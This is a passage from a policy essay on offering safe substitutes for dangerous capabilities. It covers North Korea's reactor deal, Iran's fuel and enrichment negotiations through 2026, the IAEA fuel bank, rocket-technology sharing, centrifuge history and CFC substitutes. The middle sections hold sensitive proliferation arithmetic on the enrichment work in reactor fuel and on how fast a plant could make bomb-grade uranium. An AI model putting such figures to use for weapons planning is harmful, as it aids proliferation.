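The reactors soon fell behind schedule. Republicans critical of the deal won control of Congress within weeks of its signing, and money for the oil often came late. The consortium responsible for the reactors, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, spent years negotiating terms with North Korea. A North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea in 1996 and a North Korean rocket flew over Japan in 1998, which made both countries less willing to pay. The consortium poured the first concrete in August 2002, when the first reactor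 should have been nearly finished.

Two months later American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Work on the reactors stopped later that year.

The reactors were an odd choice for supplying electricity, because North Korea's weak grid could not have handled such large units without major repairs. Christopher Lawrence, in *Normalization by Other Means* (2020), argues that their main value was as a sign of American commitment. A promise of normal relations is easy to make and break, whereas building a power station requires heavy spending, and everyone can see whether work is progressing. Once finished, the reactors would also have tied the parties together through fuel, spare parts and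 training. On this reading, North Korea could estimate p from progress at the building site, and little was visible there for most of the 1990s.

Lawrence's argument explains why North Korea might have kept its plutonium frozen while it looked for another route to the bomb. The same behaviour fits a government that meant to cheat from the start. The timing of the purchases could help separate the two explanations. If North Korea began buying enrichment technology from Pakistan before the delays became serious, the delays cannot have been its original reason for buying. But outsiders disagree about when the purchases turned into a real enrichment programme.

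The offer did much better at limiting the size of North Korea's arsenal than at preventing North Korea from building one. During the freeze, North Korea separated no plutonium at Yongbyon for eight years. It also never completed two larger reactors, at Yongbyon and Taechon, that together could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. However, it kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage under inspection, and it extracted their plutonium after the freeze collapsed.

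### Iran's experience of foreign supply

The Shah's Iran was a favoured customer. It signed two provisional contracts in 1974, received offers of conditional contracts for six more reactors, and bought a share in Eurodif. When the United States proposed a multinational reprocessing plant, Iran objected mainly to the loss of control. The American ambassador, Richard Helms, reported that the Iranians resented the plan as a device to impose international control and thought it ridiculous to expect close cooperation with their neighbours.

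Washington next offered to supply fresh fuel and buy back the used fuel. Iran refused in 1976. After Carter took office, it became more flexible and gave up the idea of reprocessing on its own. Negotiators initialled an agreement in August 1978, but neither government had signed it when the revolution came a few months later.

After Iran's revolution, the United States stopped supplying fuel for the research reactor it had sold to Tehran in the 1960s. The West German builders left the power station at Bushehr unfinished, and Iran received no enriched uranium from Eurodif, although it owned a share of the company. The new government was partly responsible, since it cancelled much of the Shah's programme, stopped payments and let militants hold American diplomats hostage. But when it revived the programme in the 1980s, most of the old suppliers refused to return. Iranian officials have cited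 Eurodif ever since as proof that even part-ownership of a foreign plant does not guarantee fuel.

Argentina refuelled Iran's research reactor, which makes medical isotopes, in the early 1990s. By 2009 that fuel was running low, and the United States, Russia, France and the IAEA proposed a swap. Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock, to Russia for further enrichment, and France would turn the product into fuel for the reactor. Iran would have to give up its uranium about a year before it received any fuel.

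Iranian negotiators accepted the swap in principle, but their government then insisted on a simultaneous exchange on Iranian soil. This would have protected Iran if the other side broke its word, but it would also have left the uranium in Iran until the fuel was ready. The other side wanted the swap mainly to get the uranium out quickly.

In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to deposit the 1,200 kilograms in Turkey, which would return them if the fuel did not arrive. Having a neutral country hold the uranium addressed much of Iran's distrust. By then, however, Iran's stock had roughly doubled, so depositing that amount would leave it with about as much as it had before the increase. Iran had also begun enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent and said it would continue. The United States rejected the arrangement and obtained new UN sanctions in June.

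The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich its own uranium up to 3.67 percent under strict inspection, rather than rely on foreign enrichment, and other countries lifted sanctions in return for these limits. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran's leaders could conclude that compliance did not secure the promised benefits, which matters for p even though the benefit was trade and not fuel.

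### Ten years of free fuel

By 2025 the United States wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, an Iranian diplomat called that spring's American proposal a "non-starter" that left the US position on enrichment unchanged. Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, objected in a June speech that a hundred nuclear power stations would be useless without enrichment, because Iran would have to ask the Americans for fuel and they could set dozens of conditions. He gave the failed exchange of 2010 as an example. Nine days after the speech, while talks continued, Israel attacked Iran, and the United States later joined in the bombing.

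Talks resumed in early 2026. According to TASS's *US offered Iran free nuclear fuel for 10-year uranium enrichment halt*, the American envoy Steve Witkoff said the United States had offered to pay for Iran's fuel for ten years if Iran stopped enriching uranium during that time, and that Iran had refused. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt described a larger exchange, according to Iran International's *Washington says Tehran rejected offer of nuclear cooperation before strikes* (2026). She said the offer included fuel, an end to sanctions and a joint civil nuclear programme with American investment. In return, Iran would have had to dismantle its enrichment infrastructure.

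A government that doubts its supplier risks less by stopping its centrifuges for ten years than by dismantling them, because idle centrifuges can start again fairly soon if the fuel stops, while a new plant takes years. To include this risk in the rule, let L be the recipient's loss if supply fails after it has given up its own programme, so that the offer is worth p × s − (1 − p) × L. Suppose that s = 10, p = 0.6 and keeping the programme is worth 4. If the centrifuges stand idle and L = 2, the offer is worth 5.2 and the government accepts. If it has to dismantle them and L = 15, the offer is worth 0 and it refuses.

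Distrust is only one possible reason for Iran's refusal. The fuel was also worth little to it. Iran has one working nuclear power station, at Bushehr, which Russia already supplies with fuel. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission valued ten years of enrichment for one large Iranian reactor at about $76 million, or around $500 million in today's money. That is small compared with the cost of sanctions, let alone a war. If free fuel had been the whole offer, s would have been too low to persuade Iran even with p at 1. Sanctions relief was the valuable part, and Iran had seen the United States withdraw it in 2018.

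Iran may also have wanted to keep the option of a bomb. Before the attacks of June 2025, it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, far above the level a power reactor needs. Iran says it has no plans for a weapon and enriches uranium for electricity, medicine and research. But its Bushehr power plant already runs on Russian fuel, which Iran accepted while it continued to enrich, so a shortage of reactor fuel cannot explain the programme.

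### Offers since the war began

After a ceasefire in April, the negotiations turned to Iran's enriched uranium. Russia offered to take it, but the United States refused, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says US has rejected its proposal Russia take Iranian uranium stocks* (2026). In May the United States asked for a 20-year halt to enrichment, twice as long as it had asked for before the war. Iran refused but was prepared to dilute its 60 percent uranium at home, an Iranian source told Al Jazeera, as reported in Iran International's *Iran ready to dilute enriched uranium, rejects transfer abroad* (2026). In June, when Trump said that a draft accord was ready, Iran's official news agency insisted that any final agreement should include the right to enrich uranium and keep the enriched material, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*.

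In September, American officials again raised the idea of supplying Iran with nuclear fuel. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the United States could do so if the two sides resolved the nuclear dispute, according to Middle East Monitor's *US ready to supply nuclear fuel to Iran if nuclear issue resolved* (2026). Two weeks later Mike Waltz, the ambassador to the United Nations, said American negotiators had offered to sell Iran uranium on terms like those of the United Arab Emirates. *Mike Waltz* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by Grenada Chronicle, adds that Iran had not let the IAEA into key sites since June 2025, and that Iranian officials said inspections must wait until the sites were safe from attack.

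Iran's position had changed little by early December. In November its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that it would not send "a single atom" of enriched material abroad, even to Russia, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026). Ten days later the foreign minister said that a deal on the uranium was possible if the material stayed in Iran and the terms reflected the country's needs, as El Plural's *Irán aceptaría un acuerdo con EEUU sobre su uranio enriquecido* (2026) reported. On 6 December Iran's mission in Vienna argued that no binding international instrument limits enrichment to 3 percent, according to *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Large-scale fighting has mostly stopped, but there is no settlement.

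In its reported counter-offers, Iran asks to keep the uranium and the right to enrich. If doubts about delivery were the main obstacle, it would probably ask instead for firmer guarantees, such as several suppliers or a stock of fuel delivered in advance. The counter-offers therefore suggest that b and d matter more than p, although a government that has been bombed twice during negotiations may think that no American guarantee is worth asking for.

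A clearer test would be to deliver all ten years of fuel to Iran, under inspection, before it had to stop enriching. Iran would then have no reason to worry about delivery, so any refusal would have to be for another reason. The American offers, as Witkoff, Leavitt and Waltz described them, did not include this.

### A reserve that nobody has used

The IAEA's fuel bank is meant to raise p by making the promise independent of any one government. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a metal plant in Ust-Kamenogorsk, in eastern Kazakhstan. The agency's board approved the project in 2010, and the uranium arrived in late 2019. Donors gave about $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American charity backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

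A country can buy from the bank if exceptional circumstances have interrupted supply to its power station and it cannot get fuel on the market, from another government or in any other way. It must have comprehensive safeguards in force, with no finding of diversion and no safeguards dispute before the IAEA's board. It pays the market price in advance. It does not have to give up enrichment of its own, but it may not enrich the bank's uranium further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's consent.

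The IAEA has reported no withdrawals from its fuel bank. One explanation is that the bank works like insurance, giving governments confidence even if they never make a claim. Another is that few governments worry about the risk it covers. Cleary argued in 2012, before the bank opened, that most countries had no difficulty buying fuel on the market, so an extra guarantee gave them nothing they lacked.

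The rules also exclude the countries that cause the most concern. Iran could not draw on the bank while its safeguards dispute is before the board. Most countries that qualify are on good terms with several suppliers, so their p is already high and the bank can raise it only slightly.

The bank's size also limits it. Ninety tonnes is about one full load for a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three refuellings, since reactors usually replace about a third of their fuel at a time. The bank could refuel roughly two of the United Arab Emirates' four reactors, which are about 1,400 megawatts each, once. This would give a government time to find another supplier, but it could not replace a supplier for long.

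Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 showed that the shortage a country faces may be of fuel assemblies that fit its reactors. Ukraine and several other countries with Soviet-designed reactors wanted to stop relying on Russian fuel and turned to Western companies, mainly Westinghouse. Their main difficulty was finding a company that could make these assemblies. The bank would not have solved that problem, because it stores uranium hexafluoride, which a factory still has to turn into fuel.

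A government that gave up enrichment because of the bank would be better evidence of success than the absence of withdrawals. Neither of the obvious candidates provides that evidence. The Emirates gave up enrichment in 2009, before the bank existed, and Saudi Arabia continued to seek a path to enrichment after the bank had opened, although it has no power reactor to fuel. So far, lack of demand explains the unused stock better than success does.

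## Whether the safe version can be kept apart from the dangerous one

A safe alternative that supplies much of what the dangerous version needs can bring a customer closer to a weapon, even if the customer trusts its supplier completely. Such an offer lowers c, the cost of building, in the rule b + d − c > p × s. Reactor fuel and a plant that makes reactor fuel can serve the same power station, but they lower c by very different amounts. How much of the enrichment needed for a weapon has already been done in reactor fuel can be calculated with fairly simple mathematics.

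### The work inside reactor fuel

An enrichment plant splits its uranium feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, called tails, with less. The effort depends on how much uranium the plant handles and how far it separates the two forms. In 1941 the physicist Paul Dirac found a way to measure this effort that works for any starting mixture, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* explains. Each kilogram of uranium has a value that depends only on x, the fraction that is uranium-235:

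V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as the uranium gets purer in either direction. The separative work is the value of the two streams that leave the plant minus the value of the feed:

Work = P × V(xP) + T × V(xT) − F × V(xF)

P, T and F are the kilograms of product, tails and feed, and xP, xT and xF are their fractions of uranium-235. Enrichment conserves both total uranium and uranium-235, so F = P + T and F × xF = P × xP + T × xT (MIT, *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work*, 2001).

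Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235. Suppose that the tails contain 0.3 percent, which SciPython's *Uranium enrichment and the separative work unit (SWU)* finds to be the cheapest choice when uranium costs $100 a kilogram and a unit of work costs $200. One kilogram at 90 percent then needs (0.90 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.25 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves 217.25 kilograms of tails. The values are V(0.90) = 1.758, V(0.003) = 5.771 and V(0.00711) = 4.869, so the work is

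1 × 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869 ≈ 193 units

Now suppose the plant first makes reactor fuel at 4.5 percent and a second step takes this to 90 percent. The second step's leftovers are as rich as natural uranium and go back into the first step as feed. Each kilogram at 4.5 percent takes 6.23 units, and the second step needs 23.6 kilograms, so the plant has done 147 of the 193 units before it makes anything more dangerous than reactor fuel. The table shows the same calculation for other stopping points.

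| Enriched to | Kilograms needed for 1 kg at 90 percent | Units of work already done | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 percent | 23.6 | 147 | 76 percent |
| 20 percent | 4.6 | 177 | 92 percent |
| 60 percent | 1.5 | 189 | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.0 | 193 | 100 percent |

An enrichment plant does most of its work early because that is when it removes most of the unwanted uranium. The first step processes about 240 kilograms, and the second processes less than 24.

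The figures assume a plant without losses, and the 76 percent depends somewhat on how much uranium-235 remains in the tails, the uranium left over from enrichment. It falls to 69 percent if the second step also reduces its tails to 0.3 percent uranium-235, and rises to 80 percent if the first step's tails contain only 0.2 percent. Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard (2004), in *A Fresh Examination of the Proliferation Dangers of Light Water Reactors*, similarly put fuel enriched to 4 percent "about 80 percent of the way" to bomb material.

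A country that buys fuel therefore receives about three-quarters of the enrichment work, but no machine to do the rest. To finish enriching the uranium, it would have to crush the fuel pellets, turn the powder into a gas with fluorine and run a secret enrichment plant. On the assumptions above, that plant could be about a quarter of the size of one starting from natural uranium. Gilinsky and colleagues put it at a fifth.

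A country that owns a plant for enriching reactor fuel already has the machines to make weapons-grade uranium. Suppose a large reactor uses 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5 percent each year, which takes about 125,000 units of enrichment work to produce. The 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium needed for one basic device takes about 4,800 units. Once the operators had rearranged the centrifuges, a plant built to fuel that one reactor could therefore make enough for a bomb every two weeks from natural uranium, or every three or four days from its stock of fuel. The owner can do this at any time, whereas a country that buys its fuel would first have to build and hide a plant.

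The buyer gives up little civilian benefit, because existing plants can enrich more uranium than the world's reactors need, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Proliferation Risks in Nuclear Energy Programs* (2018).

### Light-water and heavy-water reactors

The type of reactor also affects how close a civil programme comes to a weapon. Light-water reactors use ordinary water and need enriched fuel. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium because their water contains a heavier form of hydrogen that absorbs fewer neutrons. In the 1950s Britain, France and Canada had no enriched uranium to spare, so they chose designs that ran on natural uranium and began to interest Italy, Japan and India in them. The United States responded with a compact light-water design derived from naval propulsion, and sold the fuel at a price that did not cover what its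 enrichment plants had cost. By 2004 more than 350 light-water reactors were running.

American officials believed that this choice was safer as well as good for business. A light-water reactor makes customers depend on imported fuel. It also makes less plutonium for its size, and its used fuel is more radioactive and so harder to reprocess. The operator has to shut the reactor down to refuel it, which lets inspectors see when fuel leaves the core. Most natural-uranium reactors refuel while running, which makes their fuel harder for inspectors to track.

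Gilinsky, a former member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and his co-authors think these advantages have shrunk. Modern light-water reactors are so large that a standard one makes about 250 kilograms of plutonium a year. A warhead needs roughly 5 kilograms. The two reactors promised to North Korea in 1994, for example, could have made about twice as much plutonium as the reactors they were meant to replace.

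Many officials also believed that plutonium from light-water reactors was useless for bombs. American weapons laboratories contradicted this in international briefings in 1976, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Nuclear Power and the Bomb*. Gilinsky and colleagues add that the argument assumes the fuel stays in the reactor for the usual three cycles. An operator who removes it after one cycle gets plutonium that is nearly weapons-grade.

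The plutonium still needs reprocessing, and the dispute is over whether a country could do this in secret. Henry Sokolski, who runs the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center and wrote the preface to the 2004 study, says that a reprocessing plant could fit in a building 65 feet square. He estimates that a country could seize the used fuel and have its first bomb within weeks. At the time, the IAEA reviewed the camera tapes from Iran's fuel stores only every 90 days. In *Serious Rules for Nuclear Power without Proliferation*, Gilinsky and Sokolski (2014) proposed five principles to correct what they saw as the main weaknesses of the treaty system.

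Republican and Democratic administrations both took a more relaxed view. *Reactors and Bombs*, an article in the Washington Examiner, criticizes George W. Bush for saying in 2005 that he had no problem with Iran's reactor at Bushehr, only with the country's centrifuges, and Obama's officials for continuing to treat inspected light-water reactors as safe.

Despite their criticisms, Gilinsky and colleagues still consider light-water reactors generally preferable, and mainly advise against promoting them in worrying countries. To take fuel out after one cycle, a government would have to shut down a power station in full view of inspectors and would probably lose its supplier. It could do this once, quickly, but could hardly do it for years unnoticed. India and North Korea made the plutonium for their first tests in reactors that ran on natural uranium, but this is only weak evidence for the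 light-water design, since a government that wants plutonium has reason to prefer natural-uranium reactors. The light-water reactor is a useful safe alternative if inspectors check it often and suppliers react fast, but the design does little by itself to stop a government willing to break its promises openly.

### Rockets for satellites and rockets for warheads

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can usually carry a warhead to another continent, but the two uses favour different fuels. Solid fuels and "storable" liquids can stay in a missile for long periods, so its crew can fire it at once. Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen are good at lifting heavy satellites into high orbits, but they boil away, so crews have to load them shortly before launch. According to a European Space Agency history, Britain's Blue Streak missile, which burned kerosene and liquid oxygen, took so long to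 prepare for launch that it became obsolete as a weapon.

In a chapter of a NASA spaceflight history (2023), the historian John Krige describes how the US government tried to use this difference. Britain had offered Blue Streak as the first stage of a civil launcher, with a French second stage and a German third stage. The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) managed the project but had little authority over the national teams. By early 1966 the expected cost had doubled to more than $400 million, and Britain, which paid almost 39 percent of the budget, was thinking of leaving.

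The Johnson administration worried most about France, which might shift its ELDO money to missiles if ELDO collapsed. In November 1965 France had put a satellite into orbit with Diamant, a rocket that came out of its missile programme and used solid and storable liquid fuels. The fear was reasonable, since Dutch sources told American diplomats that the French military would welcome ELDO's collapse because it could free money for missiles.

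*Memorandum for the Record* (Goodby, 1966) records a March 1966 meeting at which Vice President Hubert Humphrey asked whether steering countries into space programmes would be "positive disarmament", and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara replied that it would. McNamara wanted to restrict only the narrow range of technology that would help a country deliver nuclear weapons. A month later, the State Department suggested offering the European Launcher Development Organisation help with non-storable fuels, so that European money and engineers would go into rockets of little military use.

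By July the White House had endorsed cooperation with ELDO, and officials had drawn up a generous list. It included training, the use of NASA's test facilities, advice on separating rocket stages, and close contact with the engineers of Centaur, an American upper stage that burned hydrogen. Richard Barnes of NASA proposed that Washington should refuse an item only if the buyer clearly meant it for a national programme, it would help that programme significantly, and nobody else could supply a substitute. NASA's head, James Webb, thought this left a few essentials to withhold, such as advanced guidance and the systems that bring a warhead back through the atmosphere.

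Safe and dangerous rocket technology were harder to separate in practice. The United States had already licensed the export of a storable liquid fuel to ELDO, even though it wanted Europe to avoid storable fuels. Advice on stage separation or on managing a large rocket project is also useful for missiles. A 1964 presidential order barred any help to France's nuclear delivery systems, and nobody could be sure that French engineers would not use what they learned at ELDO on those systems.

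Commercial interests also hindered sharing. Another order, from 1965, barred help with communications satellites and launchers outside Intelsat, an international consortium in which the United States held more than half the votes. Communications satellites were what the Europeans most wanted to launch, so many of them suspected that the American offers were meant to protect a monopoly. By the summer of 1967 the officials who opposed sharing had won. ELDO had meanwhile chosen a French solid-fuel stage to reach high orbit, so it had little use for American help with hydrogen.

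The prospect of American help had a small effect. In April 1966 the embassy in Paris reported that it was the only new argument for ELDO that made any impression on the British prime minister, who put off a decision to leave. Britain decided in June to leave after all, but Krige found that it eventually stayed because leaving would have meant heavy fines. Nothing in his account shows that French missile work slowed down, but Washington never delivered the main part of its offer, so the episode is a poor test of whether diversion works. It is better evidence that a supplier's agencies may not agree on which parts of a technology are safe.

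Arnold Frutkin, who ran NASA's international programmes, favoured the simpler option of selling launches. Like supplying reactor fuel, this would provide a service while revealing little of the technology behind it, since the customer gets its satellite into orbit but learns almost nothing about the rocket. Frutkin expected launch sales to reduce the incentive to develop foreign boosters and to preserve American leverage, but the Intelsat conditions were an obstacle to selling launches for communications satellites. According to another ESA history, an American task group proposed an international arrangement in 1969 that would assure countries of launches without making them depend solely on the United States. Europe built its own launcher anyway, and by the mid-1980s Ariane was taking commercial customers from the Space Shuttle.

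### Euratom and the centrifuge

American officials had tried something similar with nuclear energy ten years earlier. They promoted Euratom, a joint European atomic organisation, partly to tie West Germany to its neighbours and partly to keep European nuclear work peaceful. Krige states the second aim in the subtitle of his chapter *The United States and the Promotion of Euratom, 1955–56*, in *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe* (Krige, 2016). The officials also hoped that supplying enriched uranium would keep the Europeans dependent on the United States.

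The plan met opposition in both Europe and the United States. France wanted the option of building a bomb, West Germany disliked tight controls, and Britain preferred to compete. The US State Department wanted to share technology, but the Atomic Energy Commission feared that secrets would reach France through Euratom. By the late 1950s, other countries knew enough about nuclear technology that the American offer was less attractive. Euratom was created, but with much weaker controls than its American supporters had hoped for.

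The United States did not even control gas centrifuge technology. Manhattan Project scientists had given up on centrifuges in 1944. Prisoners of war in the Soviet Union, including the Austrian Gernot Zippe, later made them work with a needle-point bearing, looser damping and an electromagnetic drive. Wellerstein (2012), summarizing Kemp's research in *Zippe's Centrifuges*, calls these changes clever but ordinary engineering. Zippe demonstrated the design at the University of Virginia in 1958 and 1959, and his reports there appear to have been unclassified. When the United States began to restrict centrifuge research in 1960, scientists in Europe could continue working on it.

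British and American engineers exchanged centrifuge knowledge for years under a civil nuclear energy agreement. When Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands planned the venture that became Urenco, the United States demanded proof that the design contained no American secrets and threatened to end all nuclear exchanges. Krige (2012), in *Hybrid knowledge*, concludes that the British and Americans had developed the machine together, so neither could cleanly separate their own contribution. Britain was willing to accept serious friction to secure a European supply of enriched uranium, according to *Spinning into Europe* (Schrafstetter and Twigge, 2002).

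Washington eventually gave way because American inspectors thought the British centrifuge primitive and officials did not want to risk West German support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *More on Centrifuge History* (Wellerstein, 2012) reports that the British had privately warned that small centrifuge plants would be easy to hide. But neither government pressed the point, because both wanted the treaty and Britain also hoped to profit from the centrifuge. The designs Khan stole came from this project.

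Krige's reviewers drew a more pessimistic lesson from this history than he did. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 9-19* (Nuti, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2017), Alex Wellerstein argued that Krige's cases mainly show the limits of technology sharing, because the Europeans knew what Washington was trying to do and bargained accordingly. He also mentioned India, which accepted American help with space and still found the resources for a nuclear programme. Another reviewer, Or Rabinowitz, wanted Krige to engage with the research on whether nuclear help spreads weapons. Jayita Sarkar doubted that a method tried on rich allies would work on adversaries.

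Krige replied that positive disarmament failed mostly because the American agencies could not work together closely enough, largely for fear of leaks. He also thought his critics undervalue what suppliers learn about recipients. Outsiders know about North Korea's centrifuges largely because Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, kept up contacts in North Korea. This is a good argument for contact with adversaries, but a scientist's visit reveals a programme without diverting effort from it.

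### A test of separability

These cases suggest a way to compare offers before making them. A supplier can estimate how much of the work, skill and equipment needed for the dangerous version would come with the safe one, and what the recipient would still lack. The ratings below are rough judgements. The nuclear rows cover only the bomb material, so the recipient would also need a weapon design.

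| Offer | Work | Skill | Equipment | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel at 4.5 percent | About three-quarters | Almost none | None | A secret enrichment plant |
| Light-water reactor | Makes the plutonium | Some | The reactor | A reprocessing plant |
| Enrichment plant run by the recipient | All of it, if the owner chooses | Most | Nearly all | Rearranged centrifuges |
| Enrichment plant sealed and run by the supplier | As for fuel | Little, if the seal holds | All, if the host seizes it | Trained operators |
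| Hydrogen-fuelled upper stage | Little | Some | Little | A storable or solid-fuel missile, guidance and re-entry |
| Satellite launch | None | None | None | The whole missile |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because one missing part can stop a weapons programme. Fuel supplies far more of the work than a hydrogen stage does, but it is reasonably safe to offer to a country that has no centrifuges and could not easily hide any. Offering the same fuel to Iran is riskier, because Iran has centrifuges and the people who run them. Barnes's third condition also matters here, because withholding a part achieves little if the recipient can buy it elsewhere or make it at home.

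The supplier should compare how long a recipient would need to obtain the missing part with how long others would need to notice and respond. If the recipient would need three years to build a secret plant and inspectors would probably find it within one, the offer leaves two years for diplomacy or sanctions. If the recipient already has a hidden reprocessing plant and needs only weeks, inspections every 90 days may come too late.

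How easily the safe version can be kept apart from the dangerous one can change while an offer is in force. In the 1960s most enrichment took place in gaseous diffusion plants, which were hard to hide because they were enormous and used so much electricity. Fuel and bombs therefore seemed easy to keep apart. Centrifuges need much less space and power, and by Kemp's count at least twenty countries have built or acquired them. A reactor sold today may run for decades, and the safety of its fuel will depend on what enrichment and reprocessing technology its owner can obtain during that time.

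## Firms and scientists given a substitute

A chemical company whose product damages the ozone layer wants the income from that product and gains nothing from the damage, whereas a threatened government may want a bomb for its own sake. In the rule b + d − c > p × s, the company's d, the value it puts on the dangerous capability, is close to zero, so a safe product that earns as much should be enough to make it switch. The same should hold for a reactor operator who needs fuel or a weapons scientist who needs a salary.

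### Who moved first on the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which blocks ultraviolet light. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The world has now phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office.

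People disagree about whether CFC substitutes made the Montreal Protocol possible or became worth selling because of it. Before the treaty, cheap substitutes were not enough by themselves to end the use of CFCs in spray cans. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants were cheap replacements in both the United States and Europe. In the United States, big consumer brands dropped CFC sprays from 1975 under public pressure, and a ban followed in 1978. Most European governments rejected a ban, and European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays.

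CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration because it needed new chemicals. The table follows DuPont, the largest CFC producer. It draws on the histories in *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) and *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023).

| Date | Science and rules | DuPont |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–1980 | US ban on CFC sprays; proposal to limit other uses | Looks for substitutes and identifies several |
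| About 1981 | Forecasts of ozone loss fall; the Reagan administration opposes new rules | Stops the research |
| 1985–1986 | British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole; US officials call for deep cuts | Supports a worldwide limit (September 1986) |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: a 50 percent cut by 1998 | Supports the treaty |
| March 1988 | A scientific panel finds ozone already falling over the northern hemisphere | Promises to stop making CFCs |
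| 1990 and 1992 | Amendments turn the cut into a complete ban | Speeds up production of substitutes |

In September 1986, DuPont said that it had published a list of workable alternatives to CFCs in 1980, but that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone a reason to sell them. With the right incentives, it expected to introduce them in volume in about five years. A company has reason to blame the market for its own inaction, but DuPont's account is consistent with the timing of its research. It dropped the research when the threat of regulation faded and turned back to substitutes when the threat returned.

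Price explains why. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so no customer would buy them while CFCs were still on sale. Once rules removed CFCs from the market, the high price made the substitutes attractive to sell. CFCs had been barely profitable since the American spray ban left producers with too much capacity. The substitutes promised better margins. Only a few large companies could make them, and the refrigerant was such a small part of the cost of a refrigerator that buyers would hardly notice the higher price. DuPont also had little to lose, since CFCs brought in about 2 percent of its revenue.

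Profit does not explain the timing of every step. On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Greenpeace report *Du Pont*. The scientific panel then published its findings, and less than three weeks after Heckert's statement the company promised to stop making CFCs altogether. DuPont officials said nobody discussed money that week. Maxwell and Briscoe reply that the company had already decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, and that its managers knew the findings would bring tighter rules.

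### What the patents show

Some writers suspect that DuPont had a breakthrough ready and supported the treaty to profit from it. European producers suspected the same in 1986. Dugoua tested this by counting American patents that mention any of 14 candidate substitutes. For comparison, she used 28 industrial pollutants that are unrelated to ozone but had followed a similar trend before 1987.

Before the treaty, the average substitute appeared in 5.4 patents a year, with no upward trend. From 1988 to 1992, it appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400 percent. This overstates the change because many patents mention several substitutes and are counted more than once. When Dugoua counted each patent once and used a weighted mix of pollutants as a closer comparison, the increase was 84 patents a year, or 135 percent.

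Monthly patent numbers climbed gradually after the treaty, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished inventions, since they would have rushed to patent those before a rival could. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after 1987, 87 percent had never done so before. The molecules were already known, and chemists had patented some of them in the 1930s. But companies lacked evidence that they were safe to breathe, a cheap way to make them in bulk, and equipment that could run on them. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that in March 1988 American appliance makers were still waiting for DuPont to come up with a refrigerant.

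The comparison cannot isolate the treaty's effect from everything else that happened after 1987. Dugoua tested whether consumer concern explained the increase in patents and found that patents also rose for substitutes used only in industrial equipment, which consumers never see. But the panel's findings of March 1988 also signaled to companies that stricter rules were coming, and patent counts cannot separate the effect of that signal from the effect of the treaty. In both explanations, companies expected regulation before they did the research.

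Substitutes still mattered to the treaty, because the list of candidates made a first cut look affordable. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that countries sign environmental agreements only when cooperation is cheap, in which case the agreements achieve little. Dugoua answers that a modest but binding cut can make the next one cheap. To use invented numbers, suppose that in 1987 halving CFC use costs 3 and is worth 6 to the governments involved, while eliminating the rest costs 9 and is worth 5. They agree only to halve it. If companies' research then lowers the cost of eliminating the rest to 4, a complete ban becomes worthwhile. The treaty's actual targets also moved from halving CFC use to a complete ban between 1987 and 1992.

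The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. Those countries risked losing their suppliers and customers, and companies could not easily escape the rules by moving production abroad.

### Paying for the switch, and the next problem

Developing countries used less than a fifth of the world's CFCs, but their use was growing fast, and they objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties to the treaty created a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. The richer countries also promised to help developing countries get access to the new technology but refused to make their own companies license it.

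The Multilateral Fund reports that its budget grew from $160 million for 1991–1993 to $965 million for 2024–2026. It had allocated $4.5 billion by June 2026, according to its page *Pioneering environmental change*. Last month governments agreed on $695 million for the next three years, almost half of which is unspent money carried over.

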